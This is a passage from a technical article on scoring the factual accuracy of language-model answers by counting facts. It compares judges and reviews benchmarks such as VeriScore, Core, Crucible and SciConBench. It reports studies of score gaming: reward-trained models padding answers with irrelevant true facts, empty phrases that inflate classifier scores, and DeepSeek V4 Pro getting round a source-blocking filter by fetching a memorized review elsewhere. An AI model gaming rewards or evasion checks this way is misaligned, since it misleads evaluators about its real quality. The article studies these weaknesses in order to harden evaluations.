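F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and this recall, or 0 if the answer has no supported facts. If K = 64, an answer with 32 supported facts and no errors has a precision of 1.0, a recall of 0.5 and an F1@K of 0.67.

The choice of K can decide which answer wins:

| Answer | Precision | F1@K with K = 64 | F1@K with K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
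| 32 supported facts, no errors | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 64 supported facts, 32 unsupported | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes K as the number of supported facts a user wants, but evaluators rarely ask users. For VeriScore, Song and colleagues set K to the median number of facts the tested models produced in each domain. Adding several wordy models to the comparison can therefore raise K and lower the scores of concise models whose answers haven't changed.

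In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) call K "semi-arbitrary" and report the number of supported facts instead. They also object that recall can exceed 1, but the published VeriScore formula caps it at 1.

A bigger problem is that K doesn't specify which facts an answer should contain. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked a model about the immigration attorney Leon Wildes, it filled its answer with true facts about immigration law. Suppose such an answer had one fact about Wildes and 63 about the law, all true. Its F1@K would be 1.0 with K = 64, but its F1 would be 2/74, or about 0.03, against a reference with ten facts about Wildes, one of which matched.

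SAFE's relevance check should remove such facts, but some later methods leave it out. Zhao and colleagues dropped it because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in generated answers. That may be reasonable for a model not trained to maximise the score, but the Wildes answer came from an early experiment in which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained a model with a factuality score as its reward.

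Their later experiments show how much the choice of reward matters. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with different combinations of three rewards: precision, the number of supported facts (detail), and whether a judge preferred the answer to the original model's (relevance). The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, averaged over six benchmarks.

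| Reward | Precision | Supported facts per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and detail produced the highest precision and the lowest win rate. When the researchers read the answers, they found more general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. The win rate is based on a model's judgments, and the study had no human ratings, but the examples support the same explanation.

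Rewarding precision alone didn't make the answers shorter, although Chen, Kulikov and colleagues warn that one correct fact is much easier to produce than 50. This may be because their precision formula already favoured longer answers. It adds 1 to the number of facts in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so one correct fact scores 1/2 and 50 correct facts score 50/51.

### Padding with trivial and repeated facts

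Repeating a correct fact also raises precision if the evaluator doesn't remove duplicates. Suppose an answer has one correct fact and one wrong one, so its precision is 1/2. If the answer states the correct fact in five different ways, its precision under a whole-text check rises to 5/6, or 0.83.

If the code counts matches separately on the reference's side, recall stays at 1/10 and F1 rises only from 0.17 to 0.18. If the code uses one count of true positives for both precision and recall, the five copies raise F1 to 10/(10 + 1 + 9), or 0.50. Duplicates therefore distort scores most when an evaluator reports precision alone or makes the counting mistake described earlier.

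Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a biography consisting of "Biden is a human" ten times can get perfect precision from methods such as FActScore. Their remedy, Core, filters the facts after extraction and before checking. It gives each fact a weight $w_i$ and chooses which facts to keep ($x_i = 1$) or drop ($x_i = 0$):

$$\text{maximise } \sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to } x_i + x_j \le 1 \text{ if either of facts } i \text{ and } j \text{ entails the other}$$

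The constraint removes paraphrases and overlapping facts. A second constraint requires that a minimum share of the kept facts follow from their source sentences, which limits extraction errors.

The weights measure how surprising each fact is. For each domain, the evaluator or a language model writes a list of statements that are nearly always true, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous" for biographies. A small model estimates the probability of each extracted fact given each of these statements, and the weight is the negative logarithm of the highest probability. A probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 0.01, and a probability of 0.02 gives a weight of 3.9. In the experiments, Core also drops any fact that these statements entail. The evaluator then calculates precision from the remaining facts.

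The weights also help Core choose between overlapping facts. For example, it would keep "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969" over "Michael Collins was a pilot". They can also stop a system from covering every possibility. If an answer states that a coin landed heads and that it landed tails, one of them is right, so precision is 50%. With Core, only the combined statement is kept, and it is false, so precision is 0.

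Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested Core by training two models, Mistral 7B and the much older and weaker GPT-2, to write biographies that were either obvious or repetitive.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
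| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without Core, GPT-2 scored far higher when stating the obvious than Mistral did when writing normally. In another test, the researchers made about half the supported facts in good biographies false, then added padding. With enough padding, the damaged biographies had a higher FActScore than the originals, but this never happened when Core was used.

Core may also remove facts that a reader would want. On medical questions, where the base method was SAFE, it cut the score of obvious answers from 83.6% to 4.2%, but it also cut the score of ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. The ordinary answers may have contained padding too. The study compared the scores of good and bad texts without human labels for the facts, so it doesn't show whether Core removed useful facts.

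A reference limits how much this kind of padding can raise F1, because trivial facts don't raise recall. If an answer has ten matched facts and ten wrong ones, and the reference has 20 facts, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.50. Adding 20 different trivial facts that the reference entails raises precision to 30/40 and F1 to 0.60 under a whole-text check. Under one-to-one list matching, the trivial facts match nothing in the reference list, so precision falls to 10/40 and F1 to 0.33. Evaluators who use whole-text checks therefore have more reason to filter out trivial facts.

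### Sentences with no content

Some small classifiers give higher scores to text that contains no facts. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024, presented at NeurIPS 2025), Ramprasad and Wallace looked for word pairs that were unusually common in highly rated summaries and found the phrase "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence asserting that the summary follows from the document.

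On a scale from 0 to 1, four checkers (SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck) rated these phrases on their own more than 0.2 higher than the real summaries. Adding the phrases to the summaries raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the factual errors did. In one example, chosen for its large effect, AlignScore's rating of a sentence about the PlayStation 4's release date rose from 0.33 to 0.76.

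GPT-4o-mini, prompted to rate the summaries directly, barely changed its scores, but it shared the weakness described earlier of relying on its own knowledge. When sources were altered to contradict known facts, it rated a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in about 3% of cases. It made the equivalent mistake in 0.2% of cases when the sources were accurate.

Fact counting offers some protection against empty sentences, because the judge checks each fact separately and an empty sentence can't raise the scores of the other facts. But if the extraction step keeps the empty sentence, a classifier may accept it as a supported fact. An evaluator who uses a small classifier can test for this by submitting a few such sentences, both alone and added to facts it has already rejected.

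### What systems gain from knowing the evaluation

A system can also score well because its developers know what the evaluator will look for. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Insider Knowledge* with Crucible, a system they built to write reports from retrieved documents.

Crucible first generates its own nuggets from the documents as questions and answers. For each nugget, it looks for passages that support the answer and condenses each passage into a sentence with a citation. It then assembles the best sentences into a report.

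The test used 19 report requests from a 2024 TREC track, with documents in Chinese, Russian and Farsi. Human assessors wrote 10 to 20 nuggets for most requests without help from a language model. A system could more easily predict nuggets written by a model, especially one similar to its own. The judge, Auto-ARGUE, used Llama 3.3 70B to check which of the assessors' nuggets each report covered and whether its citations supported its sentences. Crucible used the same language model.

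The researchers tested three kinds of knowledge.

*Knowing the evaluation method.* Crucible was designed for this kind of evaluation. It scored 16% to 100% higher, depending on the measure, than GINGER, another nugget-based system designed for a different kind of evaluation. This is the weakest of the three comparisons because Crucible may simply be a better system.

Crucible ran its draft sentences through the prompts used by its judge, Auto-ARGUE, and discarded the sentences that failed. Filtering by citation raised the share of supported citations by 18% to 20%. Filtering by nugget raised the number of nuggets per sentence by 11% to 140%, depending on the report's length. Recall mostly fell, since a filter can only remove sentences.

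A bug had left part of Crucible's extraction prompt out of these runs. A companion paper, *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives corrected results. With both filters, citation support rose from 0.595 to 0.932, while recall fell from 0.584 to 0.562.

The researchers replaced Crucible's nuggets with the assessors' list to simulate a system that could predict the list perfectly. Recall rose by between 44% and 59%. When Crucible also used the judge's prompts, recall, nuggets per sentence, the share of relevant sentences and citation support all reached 0.97 to 0.99.

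Perfect prediction is an extreme case, but Crucible guessed some nuggets without help. For a request about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, it produced a question about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson, and that question was also on the assessors' list.

#### Were the reports any better?

Dietz and colleagues don't regard the near-perfect scores as real achievements. They checked the sentences manually and found that they did cover the nuggets, so the scores weren't simply the result of false matches. But a report written from the assessors' list shows little about how well the system would find important facts on a new topic.

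The study has little evidence on whether readers would notice an improvement. The researchers compared two reports on one topic, one from the basic system and one written with both the prompts and the nuggets. They disagreed about which report contained more relevant facts, but one researcher found the second report's citations more trustworthy. Filtering citations may therefore improve a system even though it makes the judge's citation score less informative.

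Early results from TREC 2025 point to the same problem. In a track that Auto-ARGUE judged, filtering citations raised citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and the filtered versions all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In another track, where people judged the citations, versions of the system scored between 0.59 and 0.80. The tracks had different tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the human scores varied much more between versions than Auto-ARGUE's scores for the filtered versions did.

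#### Keeping the evaluation independent

The study recommends keeping prompts and nuggets secret and testing on platforms where developers submit their systems without seeing either, such as TREC's Auto-Judge track. It also suggests combining several prompts or using a judge model that developers haven't used. Li and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Insider Knowledge*, tested DoGMaTiQ's automatically generated nuggets against Crucible. They report that basing the nuggets on documents and using a different model family from the system's (Claude instead of Llama) protected against circular scoring.

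Developers can use one set of questions to improve a system, but the final score should come from questions whose reference facts they have never seen. If a language model drafts those facts, it should be from a different family than the system being tested. The evaluator can publish the scoring method and some sample questions without releasing the test references. Once the references are public, the evaluator needs new questions, because later systems may have trained on the old ones.

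## Fact counts compared with the judge's overall verdict

A judge given the question, the reference and the answer could grade the answer directly in one short reply, while fact counting requires two lists and dozens of decisions. People can read and check those lists, and supporters also claim that fact-counting scores track correctness better than a single grade does. Few studies have tested this claim by using the same model and reference for both methods and comparing the results with human grades of real answers.

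### Why either method might do better

A judge that must check every fact is less likely to miss a wrong date in a fluent paragraph. The scale is also finer, since precision over 20 facts can take 21 values, while a grade from 1 to 5 can take only five. One mistake by the judge also changes a count less than it changes a pass or fail verdict, unless the judge repeats it across many facts, for example by reading every paraphrase too literally.

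A judge giving an overall verdict can consider importance and context. It can reject the earlier long answer that gives the solar system nine planets, even though that answer scores well on an unweighted count. Grading the whole text also preserves links between facts that splitting can lose, and it avoids extraction and matching errors. The judge may also recognise a good answer that the reference's author didn't think of.

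### Answers with known amounts of damage

Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, compared the two methods on answers that they had damaged in steps. They took 100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, with reference answers of 250 to 700 characters. They then made five versions of each answer:

1. A language model paraphrases the reference. This is level 0, with no errors.
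2. A parser marks phrases that carry facts, such as dates, numbers and the objects of verbs. A program drops any phrase that shares a content word with the question.
3. A language model ranks the remaining phrases by importance, and the program keeps a set share from the top, such as 80%.
4. The program deals these phrases into four groups, each with a mix of more and less important ones.
5. A language model replaces one group at a time with plausible but wrong details. Each level keeps the errors of the level before, so level 4 has the most.

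One reference is about US Independence Day. At level 1, the date of the Declaration changes from July 4 to August 5. By level 4, the year is 1781, the holiday is "an unofficial event" and the colonies have escaped Spanish rule.

Six open models each graded all 500 answers from 1 to 5, using the reference and a rubric covering inaccuracies, omissions and invented information. They wrote feedback before giving each grade. The fact counts came from Ragas' Factual Correctness, run with GPT-4o-mini, and from a cheaper variant in which an open model extracts the facts and a small entailment classifier checks them. Scores should fall as the damage increases, so the ideal correlation between the two is −1.

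| Method | Model | Pearson correlation | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict from 1 to 5 | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| Verdict from 1 to 5 | Gemma 3 4B | −0.63 | −0.79 |
| Verdict from 1 to 5 | Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.63 | −0.72 |
| Verdict from 1 to 5 | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | −0.71 | −0.76 |
| Verdict from 1 to 5 | Phi-4 14B | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| Verdict from 1 to 5 | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
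| Fact count (Ragas) | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Fact count with classifier | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Fact count with classifier | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |

Every fact count beat every verdict on both measures. The Ragas score was also easy to interpret because it fell from about 1 to about 0.2, which matches the roughly 20% of facts that the procedure leaves unchanged. Prometheus 2, a model trained to grade with rubrics, gave scores that covered much less of its scale.

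The gap between −0.87 and −0.74 reflects a difference in both method and model, because GPT-4o-mini counted facts but gave no verdicts. Llama 3.3 70B did both, so it provides the closest to a matched comparison. It reached −0.74 as a grader (95% interval −0.78 to −0.70) and −0.83 as the extractor in a fact count (−0.86 to −0.80). The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is probably real on this data, but a separate classifier helped with the fact count. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, several of the graders are very small, and Gharsallah and colleagues didn't thoroughly test models that reason before answering, so a current model might give much better verdicts.

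The five-step scale also weakens the verdicts' correlation with the damage. Suppose a judge grades five versions of an answer, from least to most damaged, 5, 2, 2, 1 and 1. None are in the wrong order, but the Pearson correlation between grade and damage is only −0.87, and τ, with the usual correction for ties, is −0.89. A fact count that drops by the same amount at each level gets −1 on both. Grades from 0 to 100 would have shown how much of the gap comes from the coarse scale.

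The way the answers were damaged suits fact counting even more. Each level is defined by how many facts are wrong, which is almost exactly what a fact count measures. The errors replace existing details, so the judge doesn't have to deal with missing material, true additions or a different structure. Every group also mixes important and minor facts, which removes most of the benefit of weighing facts by importance.

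Some damaged answers still answer the user's question correctly. The Independence Day text responds to a question about who the United States won its independence from, and it stays correct on that point until "British" becomes "Spanish" at level 4. Another question asks who breaks a tie in the US Senate. All five versions of the answer say that the Vice President does, while errors accumulate in details such as the article of the Constitution, a date and the count of past votes. A judge that kept giving these answers high grades would do badly in the test, although many users would agree with its grades. Gharsallah and colleagues list this as a limitation and don't know how common it is.

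To check whether the damage looked realistic, two people compared the procedure's versions with an expert's for 20 questions. In 85% of the comparisons, there was no clear preference, but the two people agreed with each other only slightly more than they would by chance.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that fact counts measure the share of wrong facts in a text more accurately than these models' grades did, but weaker evidence about whether an answer serves the person who asked. FBI, an earlier benchmark of deliberately damaged answers, supports the worry about judges' overall verdicts. According to Gharsallah and colleagues, judges missed the drop in quality in more than half of the cases on average, and did better when given a reference.

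### Human preferences between real answers

Ru and colleagues tested RAGChecker against people's opinions of undamaged answers. They took 280 pairs of answers, one for each combination of ten subject areas and 28 pairings of their eight systems. Two annotators compared each pair for correctness, completeness and overall quality on a five-step scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". For each aspect, the researchers chose the RAGChecker score that fitted it and checked whether the difference between the two answers' scores matched the difference the annotators saw.

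The strongest competing metric was Ragas' Answer Similarity, which measures how similar the answer and the reference are in meaning, without comparing individual facts. In the table, Pearson correlations depend on the size of the differences between scores, while Spearman correlations depend only on the order of the scores. All figures are multiplied by 100.

| Aspect | Measure | RAGChecker | Answer Similarity | Between annotators |
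|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Pearson | 49.7 | 41.1 | 63.7 |
| Correctness | Spearman | 47.0 | 43.2 | 59.2 |
| Completeness | Pearson | 60.7 | 53.2 | 71.9 |
| Completeness | Spearman | 58.1 | 61.4 | 68.4 |
| Overall | Pearson | 61.9 | 48.3 | 70.1 |
| Overall | Spearman | 60.9 | 57.2 | 68.9 |

On overall quality, RAGChecker's Pearson correlation was much higher than its rival's and not far below the agreement between annotators. Its lead shrank to less than four points when the correlation used only rank order, and similarity did better on completeness. With 280 pairs, gaps of three or four points could easily be due to chance. RAGChecker did worst on correctness, the aspect that fact counting should measure best.

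Another result makes it hard to credit fact counting in general. Ragas' Answer Correctness also counts facts and blends the count with similarity, but it reached only 38.0 on overall quality, ten points below similarity alone and five below ROUGE-L. Both fact counts used Llama 3 70B, so the details of extraction and matching must matter a great deal. The study doesn't show which details made the difference.

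The comparison also omits the most obvious alternative, a model that grades each answer against the reference. TruLens, another evaluation library, had a model rate how relevant the answer was to the question, without the reference, and reached 35.2. That result is little evidence of how well a verdict based on the reference would have scored. The annotators also saw critiques in which GPT-4 compared each answer with the reference, and were instructed to use them. This may have shifted their preferences towards the differences that RAGChecker counts.

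*PULSAR* (2026), a paper on a search system for business documents, includes both kinds of score. Three experts compared PULSAR with a baseline on 15 questions, without knowing which system wrote each answer. They graded completeness from 1 to 5 and marked which of 64 reference facts the answers contained. An LLM judge did the same.

| | Lead in completeness grade | Lead in fact recall |
|---|---|---|
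| LLM judge | 1.07 | 0.32 |
| Experts | 1.07 to 1.60 | 0.32 to 0.41 |

Both scores put the same system ahead by a wide margin. The experts agreed with each other about equally on both, with a κ of 0.84 to 0.96 for the grades and 0.89 for the facts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But systems this far apart are easy to rank. Telling apart two answers to one question is harder, as AutoNuggetizer's weak agreement with NIST's assessors on single questions showed.

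### What a reference does for a verdict

Fact counting always uses a reference answer, but judges often give an overall verdict without one. A comparison between the two may therefore measure the benefit of having the reference rather than the benefit of counting facts.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much a reference improves a model's verdicts on answers. Six models answered 200 questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. Three annotators marked each of the 1,200 answers correct or incorrect, counting an answer with any error as incorrect. The researchers dropped the answers without a clear human consensus and had five of the models judge the rest. Each judge did this without a reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with a reference that people had written or corrected. The table shows each judge's agreement with the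 annotators, measured as κ.

| Judge | No reference | Own answer | Human reference | No reference, questions the judge got wrong | Human reference, questions the judge got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
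| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.55 |

A human reference helped every judge, most of all on questions the judge couldn't answer. The small Qwen model with a human reference agreed with people more closely than GPT-4o did with its own answer as a guide (0.63 against 0.52). The Adobe study of data-analysis agents also found that its judge did far worse without a reference. Because a fact count uses a reference, evaluators who switch to it from a verdict made without one should expect more accurate scores, even if counting itself adds nothing.

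Judges given a reference also did much better here than text similarity, which had come very close to RAGChecker. At picking the correct answer from a pair, the best similarity model reached a κ of 0.38, while the judges ranged from 0.50 to 0.87. Business calculations probably explain part of this gap, since an answer with a wrong total can have almost the same text as one with the right total.

A judge given a wrong reference agrees with people less than a judge given none. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, agreement with people was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers as references once people had confirmed them, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with deliberately wrong references. Faulty references are common in practice. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 references they took from MT-Bench, a widely used test of chatbots, were wrong or inconsistent.

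The study didn't count facts, but a wrong reference would affect the two methods differently. If one of ten reference facts is wrong, a correct answer loses about a tenth of its precision and recall. An overall verdict might flip or not change at all. In a few cases, Krumdick and colleagues found that the judge detected the error in the reference and graded the answer correctly anyway. A fact-counting judge that follows its instructions can't do that, because it has to mark whatever the reference doesn't support.

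### The same judge with and without lists

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* comes closest to a direct test. Xinran Zhang gave the same judges the same questions, references and answers under four sets of instructions. One set asked for an overall assessment and told the judge not to list facts. The other three asked it to list the answer's facts, the reference's facts or both. Under all four, the judge then labelled the answer supported, partially supported or unsupported.

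The differences were largest on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose reference answers cover several interpretations. Half the test answers copied the reference exactly. The other half contained only some of its information, so their correct label was "partially supported".

| What the judge lists first | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (overall assessment) | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
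| The answer's facts | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| The reference's facts | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |
| Both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% |

Listing only the answer's facts made the labels less accurate than listing nothing. One question was when construction started on the Sydney Harbour Bridge. The reference gives 28 July 1923 for the bridge and 26 October 1928 for its arch, but the answer gives only the first date. Opus checked that date, found it in the reference and labelled the answer supported. The arch date was not on the list because the answer didn't include it.

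Listing the facts in both the answer and the reference comes closest to full fact counting. It beat the overall assessment by 5 to 8 points but used over 70% more tokens, and it did worse than listing the reference's facts alone. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are common misconceptions, listing the answer's facts worked slightly better than an overall assessment. On QAMPARI, where the answers are lists, the overall assessment was already over 99% accurate.

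These results don't show whether counts work better than verdicts, because Zhang scored only the final label and calculated nothing from the lists. In the Sydney example, a count would give a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, which describes the answer exactly. Code could also apply the rule for a partial label whenever the list of missing facts isn't empty. Some judges listed both sets of facts and still got the label wrong, but Zhang's results don't show whether they failed to list the missing facts or listed them and didn't use them when choosing the label.

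The ranking also depends on what "correct" means. Zhang labelled 60 of the answers by hand and accepted nine ASQA answers that were right but incomplete. One gave the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment but not the date of its passage. With these labels the order reversed. Listing the answer's facts matched 54 or 55 of the 60 labels, the overall assessment 52 or 53, and listing the reference's facts 50 to 52. The differences are tiny and come from one person's labels, but the reversal clearly arises because whoever assigns a single label has to decide how much omissions matter. Readers of precision and recall scores can decide that for themselves.

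#### Itemized grading outside question answering

Work on other tasks gives mixed results. In *PrismaCoder* (2026), three judges from different companies scored 100 pieces of code, first with one overall grade and then with a detailed rubric. Their agreement with people rose from 0.30–0.51 to 0.86–0.92 on Krippendorff's α, another measure that corrects for chance. But the people used the same rubric in the second case, so part of the rise must come from everyone following the same instructions, which doesn't mean the scores became more correct.

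*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes a procedure that splits each grading rubric into small criteria and clarifies the ones that judges interpret differently. The judges then agreed more with each other, but their agreement with people did not increase.

Adding up scores on separate criteria can be less accurate than making one overall judgment. *CriterAlign* (2026) tested how well judges predicted which of two pieces of code people preferred. A judge that compared the pieces as wholes was right 60.4% of the time. Scoring each piece on separate criteria and adding up the results was right only 47.5% to 50.3% of the time, depending on how the criteria were combined. Comparing the two pieces directly on each criterion brought accuracy to 61.8%. Criteria such as brevity and appearance conflict in a way that facts usually don't, so fact counts may not lose accuracy in the same way.

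The judge can at least closely reproduce people's fact counts. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran had people label 3,313 items from three models' list answers as correct or incorrect. The judge gave the same label 92.8% of the time, and F1 scores calculated from its labels correlated at 0.965 with those from people's labels. The human scores were also based on counting facts, so this agreement shows that the judge counts well, but not that counting is the best way to measure the quality of an answer.

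### One grade based on listed facts

Some evaluators combine the two methods by having the judge check the facts before grading the answer. In *AuthTrace*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) do this for 2,099 questions about the essays of five modern Chinese writers. The judge receives a list of claims a good answer should contain and marks each one supported, partial, missing or contradicted. It notes any irrelevant content, then grades the answer from 0 to 3. Under the prompt's instructions, the marks are "for diagnostics", the grade is "the final metric", and the judge must not bypass the claims and grade on impression.

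This lets the judge treat one mistake as decisive. One question was about how the writer Lu Xun defended himself over a telegram congratulating Maxim Gorky, which writer he had actually sent one to, and why. A system correctly replied that he had sent Gorky nothing, but it named Romain Rolland as the recipient instead of Alexander Serafimovich and scored 0 out of 3. Counting finely split facts would have given some credit for the part about Gorky. Zero is harsh but reasonable, because the answer misinforms the reader about the main point and the rubric allows a zero for a critical factual error.

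The hybrid keeps the coarse scale of a verdict, so an answer can score only 0, 33, 67 or 100 after conversion to percentages. One annotator independently graded 200 answers, and those grades had a Spearman correlation of 0.78 with the judge's. The annotator and the judge agreed on whether an answer deserved at least a 2 in 82% of cases, and most disagreements were between a 1 and a 2. When Wu and colleagues tried GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it ranked the answers similarly but graded them 10.5 points higher on average. Published grades are therefore comparable only if they come from the same judge.

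The annotator agreed more often with the judge's separate yes-or-no decisions about retrieved evidence (91.2% for recall and 88.4% for precision). These figures may be too high because the annotator reviewed the judge's decisions instead of starting from scratch. They also measure agreement about passages, not answers. AuthTrace's judge already marks every claim, so with little extra work Wu and colleagues could have calculated claim recall from those marks and tested it against the same 200 human grades, but they report only the overall grade.

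### When the verdict doesn't follow from the lists

A judge that writes both a list and a verdict can give a verdict that contradicts its list. In two of the examples *RealMath-Eval* (2026) gives from the grading of students' mathematics, the judge named the student's key error and still gave too many points. According to the paper, the judge could find errors but didn't apply the experts' standard for how many points to deduct. With fact counting, code applies that standard, so the judge can't find an error and then deduct too little for it.

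There is very little published evidence on how often a judge's verdict on an answer conflicts with its own lists of matched, added and missing facts, and none of the studies above reports it. Some benchmarks have the data to measure this. The judge in *Mr.LHDR* (2026), a test of research agents, returns both an overall verdict and a completed checklist for every answer, but the benchmark doesn't compare either with human labels.

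*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) comes closest, with judges that compare two options from their scores on several criteria. When the judges reasoned before answering, they broke the stated decision rule in only 2 of 9,720 cases. So a capable judge can usually turn its findings into the right verdict if the prompt gives an exact rule. But if, for example, one travel plan passes on cost, another passes on comfort, and the rubric gives no weights, either could win. In such cases, judges often named a winner without mentioning that they had added a preference of their own. Better reasoning can't fix this, because the rubric lacks the information needed to decide.

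Most verdict prompts for factual answers don't define how to weigh errors against correct facts. For example, "mostly correct, with some inaccuracies" leaves unclear whether one wrong dose outweighs five correct background facts. F1 has a definite rule that weights facts equally. Equal weights may be a poor choice for the question, but anyone can see them and change them.

An evaluator can have a second model check whether a judge's explanation supports its verdict. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) includes a prompt for this check, applied to each rubric item. A "true" verdict passes only if the explanation covers every required part, and a "false" one passes if the explanation identifies at least one part that is missing, contradicted or insufficient.

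A few lines of code can find the answers where the overall verdict and the fact count conflict. The most useful ones to read are those the judge marked correct despite a contradicted vital fact, and those it marked incorrect despite a high F1. The answer with nine planets would be in the second group, and in that case the verdict is right and the count needs weights. If the judge rejected an answer because it failed to recognise a paraphrase, but its lists matched every fact, the count is right. Someone has to read the answer to know which score is right, so neither should automatically override the other.

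## A full application to medical evidence summaries

SciConBench applies fact counting to medical research questions. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, built the benchmark from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews. A Cochrane review gathers the studies on one clinical question, assesses how certain their evidence is, and ends with a paragraph of conclusions, which SciConBench uses as the reference answer.

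Lead researcher Jung explains in *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* that scoring facts instead of whole paragraphs distinguishes answers that overstate weak evidence or reverse a treatment's effect from answers that are mostly true but omit a caveat that matters for a decision.

### Questions from Cochrane reviews

Each review states its objectives, and a version of GPT-5 rewrites them as a question. The benchmark grew from 9,107 questions in January 2026 to 9,214 by October because the team adds new reviews every month. Two medical students checked 100 of the questions and found that 92 were faithful to the objectives, 92 kept all the patients, treatments, comparisons and outcomes, and 96 were clear and answerable. In one failure, a review of stem cell injections for knee arthritis had a second objective, to keep its evidence up to date, and the model turned this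 into an extra question about how reviews stay current.

The reviews are online, so a system with web access could copy the answer. Jung and colleagues therefore tested systems both with open web access and with the reference reviews blocked. Their blocking software removes search results that come from Cochrane's sites, have "Cochrane" or the review's title in their own title, or appeared after the review. It also withholds web pages that mention "Cochrane" or the review's title. In a check of 150 search results and pages, the software had removed every copy of a reference review, and the few leaks were indirect, such as news coverage. DeepSeek V4 Pro still got around the blocking by using a review's identification number, which it had memorized, to fetch the article from another database. The team then closed this gap.

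### Extracting the facts, and what it costs

The same six steps turn both the generated answer and the authors' conclusions into facts:

1. A program splits the text into sentences and drops conversational filler.
2. GPT-5.1 splits each sentence into facts.
3. GPT-5.1 replaces vague references, such as "this treatment", with names.
4. GPT-5 mini rewrites any fact that lacks a comparison or a condition.
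5. GPT-5 mini removes facts that don't help to answer the question.
6. GPT-5 mini removes repeated facts within each sentence.

In the fifth step, the prompt uses the labels "Foo" and "Not Foo" instead of "relevant" and "irrelevant" so that the model applies the definition it is given rather than any other notion of relevance. The authors' conclusions skip this step because experts wrote them to answer the question. The sixth step compares only facts from the same sentence, so a supported point repeated later in the answer can still raise precision.

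Two doctors checked 469 facts from 200 sentences, half from generated answers and half from Cochrane conclusions. They judged 96.4% of the facts faithful and 96.0% complete. For 98% of the sentences, the facts together captured the whole meaning. Redundancy was a more common problem, affecting 13% of the sentences from generated answers and 6% of those from Cochrane conclusions.

The rare errors can matter in medicine. One answer said that a higher risk of lymphoma could not be excluded and gave a hazard ratio of 2.64 (confidence interval 0.93 to 7.51). The fact extracted from it included the warning but not the numbers, which a doctor would need to judge how serious the risk is.

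Using the cheaper model for the last three steps cut the cost of extraction from $0.35 to $0.13 per reference. Extraction usually costs more for generated answers because they are longer. The table gives the average cost per question for two systems, calculated from the study's totals.

| Step | GPT-5.1 without web access | o3 Deep Research with reviews blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the answer | $0.05 | $0.78 |
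| Extracting its facts | $0.40 | $0.30 |
| Judging the facts in both directions | $0.17 | $0.11 |

Across the study, extraction cost more than twice as much as judging ($1,239 versus $527). For GPT-5.1, extraction cost more than eight times as much as writing the answer. Human labels would be far more expensive, since the doctors needed about six minutes per fact, while the judge needed about two seconds.

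### Two references and a penalty for contradictions

SciConBench measures precision and recall against different texts. For precision, the judge compares each fact in the answer with the whole review and labels it supported, contradicted or not supported. For recall, it checks whether the answer states each fact in the authors' conclusions.

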